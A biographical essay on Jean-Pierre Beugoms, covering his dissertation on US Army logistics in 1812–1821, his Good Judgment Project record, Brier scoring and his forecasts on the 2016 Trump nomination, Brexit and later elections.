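# Jean-Pierre Beugoms: military historian and superforecaster

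## Training as a military historian and the start of a forecasting habit

Jean-Pierre Beugoms is a historian of the early United States Army and a professional forecaster, known mostly for his forecasting. In 2011 he joined the Good Judgment Project (GJP), the research team that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a US intelligence forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. He became one of its first superforecasters, GJP's name for the participants who were most accurate on scored questions. He later forecast for Good Judgment Inc, a company that grew out of the project and sells forecasts. Many readers first learned of him from *Think Again* (2021), a popular book by the organizational psychologist Adam Grant.

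Most of what Beugoms has said publicly about his life comes from one interview, which Good Judgment published on its website, apparently in early 2021. The company employed him and had a commercial interest in his reputation. There is no known independent account of his forecasting before 2011. His work as a historian is easier to document.

### The army's supply problem in the War of 1812

Beugoms completed his doctorate in history at Temple University in Philadelphia in 2018. *Jean-Pierre Beugoms*, an entry in the dissertation database of RRCHNM, a digital history center, lists Gregory J. W. Urwin as his adviser. Urwin is a prominent figure in American military history. He ran the University of Oklahoma Press's Campaigns and Commanders series from its founding in 1998 and published eighty books in it, according to Strategic Visions (2026), a Temple newsletter.

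The dissertation, *The Logistics of the United States Army, 1812–1821* (2018), covers how the army got and moved its supplies during the war with Britain and in the years just after it. The main American aim in that war was to conquer Canada, and Beugoms agrees with earlier historians that the army failed because of bad logistics. Soldiers received poor food and clothing and ran short of weapons, ammunition and fuel. He calls supply the war's "most intractable military problem," one that neither successive secretaries of war nor the commanders in the field could solve.

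Some of the trouble went back a decade. *U.S. Army Quartermaster Corps*, a reference article from the Papers of Abraham Lincoln documentary editing project, recounts how Congress shrank the army in 1802 and disbanded the Quartermaster Department, which handled transport and much of the army's supply. Civilian "military agents" took over its work. Congress restored the department only in March 1812, about three months before it declared war, so the army had to build a supply organization while fighting.

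It also had to do so for a force that was growing fast, at least on paper. *High Army Leadership in the War of 1812* (Skelton 2015, first published in 1994) puts the army's authorized size in the last year of the war at 62,674 officers and men, though the real number fell far short. Skelton also lists separate quartermaster, purchasing and ordnance departments, which Congress set up to support them, so no single office was in charge of everything a regiment needed. The quartermasters were not much of a unified service either. The National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* describes individual quartermasters attached to each army between 1812 and 1816.

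Historians had often described this breakdown, but Beugoms pays more attention to the men who had to work through it. He argues that quartermasters, both career officers and government-appointed civilians, found ways to make the system function and got better at it as the war went on. A few of them proposed changes during the war that the army adopted afterward.

### Jesup's reforms and the argument about professionalism

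After the war, officers who had lived through the shortages joined with reform-minded civilians to rebuild the system. Beugoms credits them with permanent supply departments, comprehensive regulations, effective measures to hold officers accountable, a new way of distributing food and a boom in military road building. The permanent departments were a large change because quartermaster arrangements before 1818 had been temporary and usually lasted only as long as a war, according to the National Park Service's *Quartermaster*. The reorganization put a permanent department in Washington under Brigadier General Thomas Sidney Jesup, who ran it until his death in 1860.

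Jesup is the central figure in the dissertation's account of reform. He cared far more than his predecessors had about expertise, education and training, and he wanted his department to be an elite staff of military logisticians. He also wanted it to be large enough in peacetime to support an army at war, because he objected to the usual practice of commissioning businessmen when fighting broke out. He thought such men lacked the basic skills for the job. Beugoms's finding that civilian appointees improved during the war counts against this opinion, or at least suggests that Jesup was too hard on them.

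The dissertation stops in 1821, but evidence from the Mexican War of 1846–48 suggests that Jesup got the administrative system he wanted, though perhaps not the staff he wanted to run it. According to the Papers of Abraham Lincoln biography of Jesup, spending cuts left the Quartermaster Corps struggling to support several fronts at once, but his system held up well and his logistical support was a key factor in the American success.

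Beugoms uses this history to argue that the United States Army's officer corps began to professionalize during the War of 1812, with quartermasters at the forefront, and that the postwar reforms carried the process further. Historians had long held that the army had no professional officer corps until the end of the nineteenth century.

Beugoms was not the first to push the date back. Skelton's 1992 book, *An American Profession of Arms*, covered the officer corps from 1784 to 1861. By Skelton's own description, it concentrated on the peacetime army and gave only passing attention to the senior officers of 1812, most of whom served only for the war. He covered them in a later article. Heiss's 2012 master's thesis, *The Professionalization of the American Army through the War of 1812*, also addressed the subject. Beugoms makes the case through a single branch, which histories of battles tend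 to pass over, so his contribution is narrower than a new date for the whole army.

The strength of the case depends partly on how one defines a profession. Beugoms looks for signs that include specialized expertise, formal training and a lifetime commitment to service. A historian can check the last of these. He described the dissertation to Good Judgment as a "collective biography," a study that assembles the careers of many members of a group and looks for patterns across them. He reconstructed those careers from army registers, college registers, local histories, genealogies and officers' letters. He traced the politics of supply and reform through the private and official correspondence of officers and secretaries of war, which he found in published government documents and in manuscript collections at the National Archives, the Library of Congress, universities and historical societies.

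Sources such as army registers show how long officers served, but it is harder to tell from them when officers began to share a professional ethic. Jesup's hopes for his department do not prove that his subordinates met them. His staff was also small, with two majors and twenty-eight captains according to the National Park Service. These thirty officers could have been a vanguard, as Beugoms says they were, but their careers are not enough to show what the rest of the officer corps was like.

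At the time of the interview, Beugoms was turning the dissertation into a book. The book does not appear to have been published by late 2026, and no later article or review by him on the subject has turned up. The dissertation is his only identifiable work of historical scholarship so far. *Warfare and logistics along the US-Canadian border during the War of 1812* (Dishman, 2021) partly overlaps with the dissertation, covering the fighting in the frontier region where most of the war took place.

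### First forecasts

Beugoms was forecasting long before he wrote the dissertation. When Good Judgment asked him how he started, he first described his maternal grandfather, who followed the Second World War for the government of Haiti and predicted in 1940 that Germany would quickly defeat the French and British forces. Beugoms thought this might be why he took up forecasting, and said that as a young man he sensed he would be good at it. He did not attribute his skill to his training as a historian.

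Beugoms gave two examples of his early forecasts. In 1991, before the ground war against Iraq, the media expected an amphibious assault. Beugoms says he predicted that General Norman Schwarzkopf would instead choose a "left hook," a wide sweep around the Iraqi forces through the desert to the west, which is what happened. He also says he foresaw the success of NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, while pundits insisted that nobody could win a war from 10,000 feet.

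Beugoms recalled these forecasts some twenty and thirty years after the events, and no dated record of either has come to light. His recollections may well be accurate, but people remember their hits more readily than their misses, and two successes are weak evidence of skill unless we know how many other predictions he made in those years. He also did not say how confident he had been. The Yugoslav case differs slightly from the Iraqi one because, by his own account, he had begun writing forecasts down by 1999. If he recorded that forecast, he has not published it.

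The record-keeping grew out of the 1994 midterm elections, in which Republicans took control of both houses of Congress. As Beugoms remembers it, nearly every pundit wrote off President Bill Clinton's chances of re-election in 1996, and he wondered how they could be so sure. His interest in forecasting elections began with a book by the historian Allan Lichtman that offered a do-it-yourself method for predicting presidential elections without polls.

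### Lichtman's Keys to the White House

Lichtman developed the Keys in 1981 with Vladimir Keilis-Borok, a Russian geophysicist and mathematician who worked on earthquake prediction. They looked at presidential campaigns back to 1860, according to *The 13 Keys to the White House*, a page from Lichtman's own American University. They treated an election somewhat like an earthquake and searched for conditions that had gone with stability (the party in the White House stays) or upheaval (it loses). INFORMS (2012), a publication of the operations research society, describes the statistical procedure as choosing the variable that most improves prediction, then the one that adds the most to that, and so on. Many other variables they tried had little effect.

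The result was a list of thirteen statements, each worded so that "true" favors the party in power. Some concern that party's political position, such as whether its candidate is the sitting president or whether anyone seriously contested its nomination. Others cover the economy, social unrest, scandal, success and failure abroad, and the charisma of the two candidates. None uses opinion polls. All thirteen count equally, and the party in power is predicted to win if five or fewer are false and to lose if six or more are. PollyVote, a site run by forecasting researchers, describes the underlying theory as the view that a presidential election is a referendum on how the incumbent party has governed and that campaign tactics matter little.

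This made Clinton look stronger than the pundits thought, because a predicted defeat required six false keys and the Republican victory of 1994 had turned only one false. That was the first key, which is true if the president's party holds more seats in the House of Representatives after the midterms than it did after the previous ones. The Christian Science Monitor's *The 13 Keys to the Presidency* (1996) printed the full list in April 1996 and counted four keys against Clinton. Besides the House seats, he had brought about no major change in national policy, had no major foreign or military success, and did not qualify as charismatic or a national hero. That left him two keys short of a predicted defeat, and he won in November.

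It is unclear when Beugoms reached his conclusion. He remembers the book as *Keys to the White House*, but Lichtman published one version with Ken DeCell in 1991, and another edition came out in 1996. A prediction made with the method in early 1995 would have been bolder than one made in the summer of 1996.

The Keys have weaknesses as a way to learn forecasting. Several require a judgment call, as *The Keys to the White House* on Kris Yotam's wiki points out, and two honest users may disagree about whether a candidate is charismatic. A search through many variables can also usually find thirteen that fit 31 past cases, the number of presidential elections from 1860 through 1980, so the system should be judged on elections its makers had not yet seen. American University credits it with predicting every result correctly from 1984 onward, but that count must include 2000, when Lichtman picked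 Al Gore, who won the popular vote but lost the presidency. In 2024 Lichtman picked Kamala Harris, who lost to Donald Trump.

The method also predicts only a winner, without estimating how likely the win is. It makes the same prediction for a president with no false keys as for one with five. By his own account, Beugoms drew a looser conclusion from the system in Clinton's case, that the president's position was much better than people supposed.

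### Keeping score

After the 1994 midterms, Beugoms began systematically tracking his own forecasts alongside those of pundits, and forecasting became a hobby. He told Good Judgment that he wanted to show he was better than the pundits. He did not explain how he decided whose forecasts were better, which is hard to judge because a commentator who declares a president finished gives no probability and often no deadline.

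A probability forecast assigns a numerical chance to a precisely worded event with a deadline, so that anyone can score the forecast afterward. A former GJP researcher writing in Scientific American gives the example of a forecaster who assigns Angela Merkel an 80 percent chance of winning Germany's 2013 election.

One place to look for such a number is the base rate, meaning how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. For Clinton in 1995, a forecaster might have asked what became of earlier presidents who lost both houses of Congress at a midterm and then ran again. The two most recent, Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower, both won. Two cases are far too few to justify a confident forecast of victory, but they should have given pause to anyone confidently forecasting defeat. (Beugoms does not mention using this comparison.)

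A single result is weak evidence of whether a probability was right, since events with a 20 percent chance do happen. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen. Calibration alone is not enough, however. Someone who knows only that it rains on three days in ten can say "30 percent" every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

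The Brier score rewards calibration and also rewards a forecaster for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. For a question with two possible outcomes:

Brier score = (f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)²

Here f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities the forecaster gave to the two outcomes, and o is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the other. If he gives an event a 70 percent chance and it happens, he is off by 0.3 on each outcome and scores 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. If he had said 20 percent, he would have scored 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 2, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.5. Some researchers count only one of the two outcomes, which halves these figures.

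Because the errors are squared, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability he really believes. If he believes that an event has a 70 percent chance and reports that, he can expect an average score of 0.42 (0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it doesn't). If he rounds up to certainty, he scores 0 when he is right and 2 when he is wrong, for an average of 0.60. A pundit's habit of sounding sure would therefore worsen his average score. Beugoms has published no scores of this kind from his hobby years, for himself or for the pundits he was trying to beat.

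## From the Good Judgment Project to professional forecasting

In 2011 Beugoms learned of the Good Judgment Project (GJP) from the blog of Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts. GJP scored its participants' forecasts, and Beugoms told Good Judgment that he joined to prove to himself that he was good at forecasting geopolitics.

### The IARPA tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournament to learn how to get the most accurate forecasts from a large crowd. Five university-based teams competed, each with its own volunteers and way of combining their answers. After the second year IARPA stopped funding every team except GJP, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, and GJP spent the last two years competing against control groups, intelligence analysts and accuracy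 targets.

The tournament had about 500 questions, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters Who Have Turned Future-Gazing Into a Science* (2021). One asked whether Robert Mugabe would cease to be president of Zimbabwe by September 30, 2011, and another whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile before May 10, 2014. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days. Forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they wished.

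GJP calculated a Brier score for each day a question was open and then averaged the days. Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, give the example of someone who puts an event at 60 percent for fifteen days and at 85 percent for the next fifteen, after which it happens. The daily score is 0.32 in the first half and 0.045 in the second, averaging about 0.18. Someone who said 85 percent from the start would have scored 0.045. Forecasters therefore did better by being right early, and could not fix a bad score by switching to the correct answer on the last day.

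The benchmark for the teams was the simple average of a control group's forecasts. GJP beat it by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, according to figures collected in Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019). Kokotajlo takes the percentages to mean reductions in Brier score. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019), by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, gives a lower figure of "as much as 60%."

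Part of that margin came from an algorithm. GJP averaged its volunteers' forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records. It then usually pushed the result toward 0 or 100 percent, because each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows, so an average of their cautious numbers tends to be too cautious. For example, if the average is 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3, squaring the odds gives 49 to 9, or about 84 percent. (GJP estimated the exponent from its data; two is only an illustration.) The whole system produced the victory over the control group, so that result doesn't measure any one volunteer's skill.

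### A late start and second place

Beugoms joined the first season, which ran from September 2011 to April 2012, after it had started. GJP gave him the average score on every question that had closed before he arrived. It did the same for questions a forecaster skipped, which pulls a forecaster's total toward the middle. For example, if a newcomer averages 0.25 on 50 of the season's 85 questions and the group average is 0.40, his official score is 0.31. He finishes behind a rival who averaged 0.30 on all 85.

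Beugoms says he began in the middle of a group of about 270 and finished second. The late start makes this more impressive in one way, because he had to outperform most of the others by enough to make up for the average scores. But it also means his ranking was based on fewer of his own forecasts.

His group was presumably one condition in an experiment, though he does not say which. GJP randomly assigned its 2,246 initial participants to different kinds of training and ways of working. Some forecast alone, some forecast alone but could see the distribution of the crowd's answers, and some worked in teams of up to 25. Others traded in a prediction market, where the price of a contract serves as a probability. Leaderboards ranked people only against others in the same condition. The conditions without a market started with 177 people on average, so a group of 270 is larger than expected. Latecomers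 like Beugoms may account for some of the difference.

At the end of the season, GJP put the five best forecasters from each of its twelve conditions into five elite teams of twelve. These sixty people were the first superforecasters. GJP did the same each year with roughly the top 2 percent. Horowitz and colleagues add that forecasters had to answer at least 45 questions to qualify, and that if someone declined, GJP offered the place to the next most accurate person. If GJP held Beugoms to the 45-question minimum, he answered more than half of the first season's questions despite joining late.

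### Working in an elite team

Beugoms's team included Sandy Sillman and Tim Minto, who by his account were the top-ranked forecasters of the first and third years. He says he learned a lot from them and improved considerably after the first season, which he thinks he could not have done alone. He doubts he could maintain his current level without other superforecasters' criticism, and says that reading their written reasons has "saved my Brier score" many times.

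This kind of collaboration can go wrong because people in groups often defer to a leader or to the majority. GJP's teams had some protection against that because they had no assigned leaders and most members wrote under usernames. Each person also entered his own probability, so a dissenter did not have to give in, and everyone could see afterward who had been right.

GJP's results suggest that teams and training both helped. The training took only about 45 minutes and covered such things as base rates, averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues give these average Brier scores for the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

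| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters did about as well in a question's first week as untrained people working alone did in its last week. Training helped less, and less consistently, than working in teams. It didn't help ordinary teams in the first and last weeks, though its benefit was clearer in the first year.

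The superforecasters also put in far more work. They answered 95 questions on average, compared with 61 for members of ordinary teams, and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6. Revising forecasts matters because early certainty is often misplaced. Among all forecasters, predictions of 100 percent made in the first fifth of the period a question was open were right only about 70 percent of the time, and many people never revised them.

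Elite teams might do well simply because GJP filled them with good forecasters. To isolate the effect of the teams themselves, Horowitz and colleagues compared people who had barely qualified for an elite team with people who had barely missed. The two groups were almost equally accurate in the first year, so a gap between them in the second should mostly be an effect of the invitation. Those invited did better by 0.265 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.035, a gap much too large to be due to chance. The invited group includes people who declined, so the benefit of joining was probably greater.

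This is good evidence for Beugoms's view of teamwork, although it is an average and he may have gained more or less than others. It also doesn't show why the teams helped. Members had more information and may also have had better discussions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that people in elite teams were more likely than others to share news and ask their teammates questions. In ordinary teams, members who commented more also tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2), and more committed people may both comment more and forecast better.

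### How much one season can show

Beugoms's second-place finish in his group of 270 could have been luck, since someone would have finished second even if everyone had been equally skilled. If the ranking had been mostly luck, the top forecasters should have fallen back toward the average the next year, which statisticians call regression to the mean. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), a paper by the GJP researchers, reports that superforecasters as a group avoided this two years in a row.

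That is strong evidence of skill, but GJP retested these people after moving them into elite teams, and the benefit of teamwork could have hidden some decline in their performance. According to Kokotajlo, about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, whereas only about 2 percent would have done so by pure luck. This supports the case for skill, though a high rank was not permanent.

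Estimates of how consistently forecasters perform vary with the measure. Kokotajlo gives a correlation of 0.65 between performance in one year and the next. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, report lower correlations for leaderboard ranks, 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. They also report 0.75 when researchers split the questions randomly in two and adjusted the scores for difficulty. The measure we have for Beugoms is a leaderboard rank. Leaderboard ranks are noisier, partly because they include those average scores for skipped questions.

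If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between seasons is 0.4, we should expect someone who finishes second of 270 to place at roughly the top sixth of a similar group the next time. With a correlation of 0.65, that rises to roughly the top 5 percent. The result is therefore a good reason to think Beugoms was better than most of the volunteers, who were an educated and motivated group, but it doesn't establish that he was the second-best forecaster among them or how he compared with the other superforecasters.

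One surprise can also reorder the top of a leaderboard. A first-year question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20 percent, the base rate for a period of that length, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed quietly. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams averaged a poor 1.44 on it, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Over 85 questions, scoring 1.44 instead of 0.10 on one of them adds about 0.016 to a forecaster's average. Horowitz and colleagues describe the differences among the top forecasters as similarly small.

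Scores from more seasons would help to show how good Beugoms was, but none of his from the later years have been found. Some superforecasters' scores are public, including that of Doug Lorch, whom Kokotajlo names as the best of the second year, with 0.14. Beugoms says that five of the top seven people in his first-year group were still forecasting for Good Judgment about a decade later. This suggests that they stayed interested and that the organization still wanted them, but it is only indirect evidence of their accuracy.

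### Good Judgment Inc and Good Judgment Open

Good Judgment Inc invited Beugoms to become a professional superforecaster when it started in the autumn of 2015. The company makes its money from consulting, training workshops and access to its forecasters, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*. The work resembles what the elite teams did in the tournament. Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* explains that staff help a client frame a question, and that the superforecasters then discuss it on a private platform and update their probabilities as news comes in.

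Framing questions takes some effort because clients rarely ask ones that can be scored. Popular Science gives the example of a pet store that wants to know whether cats will become more popular than dogs. The forecasting company might break this into several narrower questions with deadlines, such as whether public approval of cats will rise in polls by a certain month, and let the store draw its own conclusion from the answers.

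The company's main attraction for Beugoms was its range of subjects. IARPA had limited its tournament to geopolitical and economic questions that did not touch on US policy. This frustrated him because he most enjoyed questions about US elections, military operations and domestic policy. The company asked about all three, and it started just as the 2016 presidential race was beginning, in time for his well-known forecast about Donald Trump.

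Beugoms placed second in a tournament that had no questions on American elections, the field in which he later became known. Skill does carry over between subjects to some extent. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, which found a correlation of 0.39 between calibration inside and outside a person's specialty. Because that correlation is moderate, his election forecasts should be judged on their own record.

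The company also runs Good Judgment Open, a public site where anyone can submit forecasts, and may invite people who do well there to become professional superforecasters. A newcomer can therefore follow a route similar to the one Beugoms took through GJP. By its own count, the company had 1,132 questions live across its platforms in 2024, including 151 from clients and subscribers.

Because Good Judgment sells his forecasts, Beugoms's praise for working with other superforecasters also promotes the company's product. He may well be sincere, and the GJP experiments support his view, but Tetlock, one of the researchers, also co-founded the company. Konstantinos Nikolopoulos of Durham University offered some outside support, telling Popular Science that others had confirmed the accuracy of superforecasting. He and his colleagues found two superforecasters among 314 people in nine months, but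 he questioned how useful such a small and expensive group could be.

It is unclear whether Beugoms still forecasts for the company in late 2026. The interview, from about 2021, calls him a professional superforecaster, and no confirmation with a later date has turned up. Good Judgment's *Forecasting Services* page profiles only some of the company's forecasters, so a missing profile would not show that he had left.

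## His election forecasts and the method behind them

On November 18, 2015, Beugoms gave Donald Trump a 68 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, when most experts expected Trump to fade. Trump became the nominee the following July. The forecast remains Beugoms's best known, and Adam Grant discusses it at length in *Think Again*, presenting Beugoms as an example of someone who changes his mind well.

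### Trump and the 2016 nomination

According to Grant, Beugoms gave Trump a 2 percent chance when Trump declared his candidacy in June 2015. He began to question that figure as Trump rose in the August polls, and by mid-September he had raised it above 50 percent. Grant contrasts him with Nate Silver, who ran the site FiveThirtyEight.

| Chance of Trump winning the nomination | Beugoms | Silver |
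|---|---|---|
| First estimate, mid-2015 | 2% | 2% |
| September 2015 | above 50% | about 5% |
| November 2015 | 68% | 6%, according to Grant |
| Early January 2016 | unknown | 12 or 13% |

Beugoms's figures all come from Grant. Fortune (2016) gives Silver's first and last figures, and Shenk (2016), in *Democracy's Revenge*, gives the one for September. Grant does not date Silver's 6 percent figure or say where he published it, and no other source for it has turned up, though it fits between the September and January numbers. In November, Silver gave only a range, which Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes as above zero but "(considerably) less than 20 percent." Beugoms and Silver clearly disagreed by a wide margin, though its exact size is uncertain.

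They had all started at 2 percent, so the difference came from how much weight they gave to evidence from the next few months. Going from 2 percent to 50 percent multiplies the odds by 49, while going from 2 percent to 5 percent multiplies them by less than 3.

Only the November forecast has a public record. Good Judgment Open, the company's public site, posted the question *Who will win the Republican Party nomination for the US presidential election?* (2015) on November 17, with six named candidates and "none of the above" as the options. In a comment on the site, a user whom others address as Jean-Pierre predicted a Trump win, using the phrases that Grant quotes from Beugoms. The user also mentioned that Bobby Jindal had left the race that day. Jindal withdrew on the evening of November 17, US time, which fits Grant's date because the site's clock runs several hours ahead.

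The comment does not include the 68 percent figure, so Grant's account is still the only source for it. The two earlier figures predate the question, so Beugoms must have written them down elsewhere or remembered them. He kept records of his own forecasts, but Grant does not mention seeing any.

If the question had been only whether Trump would win, a forecast of 68 percent on Trump would earn a Brier score of 2 × 0.32², or about 0.20, and a forecast of 6 percent would earn 2 × 0.94², or about 1.77. With seven options, the score also depends on how a forecaster divides the rest of his probability. Beugoms would have scored 0.20 if he had put the other 32 percent on a single rival and 0.12 if he had spread it evenly over the other six options. For someone with 6 percent on Trump, the range is 1.03 to 1.77. These scores are for one day of a question that stayed open for eight months, so they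 are not either man's final score.

Beugoms gave Trump about eleven times the chance of winning that Silver did. For a single event, that is respectable evidence in Beugoms's favor. However, 3,092 people answered the question, so some were bound to give Trump a high chance early on, whether for good or bad reasons. Grant also wrote his account after everyone knew the result.

### How he got there

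The case against Trump was also credible. Hans Noel, a political scientist at Georgetown University, wrote in July 2015 that Trump had "literally no chance of winning." Noel had co-written an influential book arguing that party insiders largely decide nominations, and the insiders did not want Trump. On the day of Beugoms's forecast, Ballotpedia's *Presidential Nominating Index* (2015) published a survey of 124 Republican insiders, who ranked Marco Rubio as the likeliest nominee. Many thought voters would tire of outsiders like Trump and the surgeon Ben Carson.

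Grant writes that Beugoms listed the pundits' reasons why Trump could not win, then looked for evidence that both they and he were wrong. One common argument was that Trump appealed only to a faction of the party. Beugoms checked this against polls that broke down Trump's support by type of voter and found that Trump was popular across the main Republican groups. A factional candidate tends to stop gaining support as rivals drop out and their supporters unite behind someone else, so Trump's broad appeal made the argument that he would collapse much weaker.

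Another argument was that, historically, Republicans did not nominate people who had never held government office. Beugoms conceded the pattern in his comment but pointed out that the party had nominated the businessman Wendell Willkie in 1940. That exception showed that an outsider could win the nomination, though not that it was likely.

Grant says that statisticians were attached to their ways of combining polls, whereas Beugoms paid more attention to things that were hard to measure. He quotes three of these from the comment: Trump's skill at manipulating the media, his name recognition, and immigration as a winning issue. But Beugoms listed polls first. Trump had led nationally for more than 100 days, was ahead by double digits in New Hampshire, and had small leads in Iowa, South Carolina and Florida. Beugoms listed Trump's personal fortune next, followed by the three items Grant quotes.

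A forecaster could have picked Trump from the polls alone. Sam Wang, who ran the poll-analysis site Princeton Election Consortium, judged in its *The Second Phase of Realignment* that Trump's polling position was as strong as those of George W. Bush and Al Gore in 2000. Only one earlier candidate with a lead that size had lost, in the close Democratic race of 2008. Wang later argued in the site's *Did data journalism lose* (2016) that Trump became recognizable as a serious contender sometime between July 2015 and January 2016. He thought FiveThirtyEight had gone wrong by committing early to a theory of how Trump would collapse. Beugoms seems to have done better than Silver partly by taking the polls more seriously and treating the less measurable factors as reasons to believe that Trump's lead would last.

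The comment also shows a habit that Grant describes. When Beugoms makes a forecast, he writes down the conditions under which it should hold and those that would change his mind, so that he does not get attached to a bad prediction. In the comment, he asked which early state Rubio could win and concluded that Rubio had to take New Hampshire. He wrote that Carson would stay viable if he won Iowa and then South Carolina, and that Ted Cruz's chances would improve only if Carson's support crashed or Rand Paul quit.

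Beugoms got several details wrong. He thought Carson had an excellent chance in Iowa, where Carson finished fourth. He gave Cruz a 2 percent chance, and Cruz won Iowa and became Trump's main rival. But Carson's support crashed that winter, which was one of the conditions Beugoms had set for raising Cruz's odds. He had already raised them a few points by then, after another user said his figure was too low. He correctly predicted that there would be no brokered convention, in which no candidate arrives with a majority of delegates. He also expected the field to shrink to two by early March, but it took longer.

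### His advice

Beugoms told Good Judgment that forecasters should question assumptions with little or no evidence behind them, because that is the best way to find where the crowd is wrong. The Trump forecast is a good example. He added that this works only for people who are good at evaluating evidence, and recommended books on critical thinking.

He also advises against trusting one's gut, and considers doing so the pundits' main mistake. He has noticed that his own forecasts get worse when he relies on snap judgments or shortcuts. He thinks a forecast should come only from slow, deliberate thought, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 2. He was less strict in 2015, when he wrote of having "a strong feeling" that Carson would not last, although he went on to give reasons.

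Looking for chances to stand apart is somewhat risky, because crowds of forecasters are often right, and a forecaster gains nothing by disagreeing with them when they are. The advice is safest as a way to choose which assumptions to check, departing from the consensus only if the evidence supports it.

### Switching to Clinton

Beugoms did not want Trump to win the nomination. This exposed him to desirability bias, the tendency to think an outcome is more likely because one wants it or less likely because one dreads it. He told Grant that he overcame this bias because he cared more about being the best forecaster.

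In the spring of 2016, Beugoms saw the media coverage of Hillary Clinton's emails as a warning sign for her, and for another two months he kept predicting that Trump would win the presidency. By summer he was losing sleep over the prospect, and he changed his forecast to Clinton. He says he focused on whatever favored her because he badly wanted Trump to lose, and he describes the switch as a way of coping with "this unpleasant forecast I had issued."

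Grant gives no probabilities for either forecast, so it is impossible to calculate how much the switch hurt his score. The switch put him on the same side as the crowd. The 4,493 forecasters on the Good Judgment Open (2016) question about the presidency finished at 76 percent for a Democrat and 24 percent for a Republican, which scores about 1.16. If Beugoms had stopped at 50 percent, he would have scored 0.50.

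He may be a little hard on himself. Clinton led in most polls that summer and Trump won narrowly, so a forecaster with no feelings about either candidate could reasonably have considered her the favorite. But by Beugoms's own account, the polls weren't why he changed his mind. Kjirste Morrell, another top forecaster in Grant's book, made a similar mistake. She knew that Trump could win but did not want to think it probable.

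The episode also complicates Grant's argument that the strongest predictor of forecasting success is how often people update their forecasts. GJP's superforecasters did revise far more often than its other volunteers, but Beugoms's change to Clinton was also an update, and it made his forecast worse. Frequent revision presumably helps because good forecasters are usually responding to news.

### Brexit, Senegal and the 2019 British election

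According to Grant, Beugoms's forecasts on the 2016 Brexit referendum stayed around 50 percent, when most of his competitors thought Leave had little chance. The crowd in Good Judgment Open's *Will a majority of voters in Britain's upcoming referendum elect to remain* (2016) ended at 25 percent for Leave. The political science site Good Authority noted that prediction markets also gave Leave a 25 percent chance at one point in the campaign, when Leave led the polling average by 46 to 45. The site offered a reason to trust the markets over the polls: in earlier votes on separation in established democracies, polls had tended to point to a split, and bettors had correctly bet against it.

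When Leave won, a forecast of 50 percent earned a Brier score of 0.50 and one of 25 percent earned about 1.13 (lower is better). Beugoms did better than the crowd by taking seriously an outcome that the polls showed as a toss-up, but he did not predict Brexit, and some people came much closer. Good Judgment Open ranks forecasters by how far their Brier scores fall below the crowd's, and the top five on this question were ahead by 1.05 to 1.07. Someone who stayed at 50 percent would have been ahead of a crowd that stayed at 25 percent by about 0.63. The leaders must have given Leave a very high probability, though one bold guess can be enough to top the rankings on a single question.

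Grant also credits Beugoms with predicting that the incumbent would lose a presidential election in Senegal, when other forecasters expected the president to win decisively. This was presumably the 2012 election, in which Abdoulaye Wade lost to Macky Sall during the first season of the GJP tournament. Sitting presidents usually win re-election, so Beugoms was forecasting against a strong base rate. Grant doesn't give Beugoms's reasons or the probability he assigned.

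Beugoms did badly at forecasting the British general election of December 2019. In late August he briefly thought that the Conservatives had a decent chance of a majority and that Labour would be hurt more by its position on Brexit than people expected. Few others agreed, and he dropped the forecast because he did not trust his knowledge of British politics enough. The Conservatives won a majority of 80 seats.

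He was annoyed at first to have missed a chance to beat the crowd. Later he decided that he had understood the election only superficially and had relied on the polls to make up for it. For example, he knew very little about opinion on Brexit in the marginal seats, the closely fought districts that decide British elections. He had also relied on polls in 2015, but he had examined them in detail to see who Trump's supporters were. That gave him a reason to stay with an unpopular forecast, and he had no comparable reason in the British case.

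### The 2020 elections and Georgia

In 2020 Beugoms considered it most likely that the Democrats would win the presidency, the Senate and the House of Representatives, and they won all three. He told Good Judgment that he also correctly forecast voter turnout, campaign spending, the timing of Trump's "concession" and the date Trump would leave office. He did not give his probabilities. The three contests had eight possible combinations of winners, so he could have rated this one the most likely and still given it less than a 50 percent chance.

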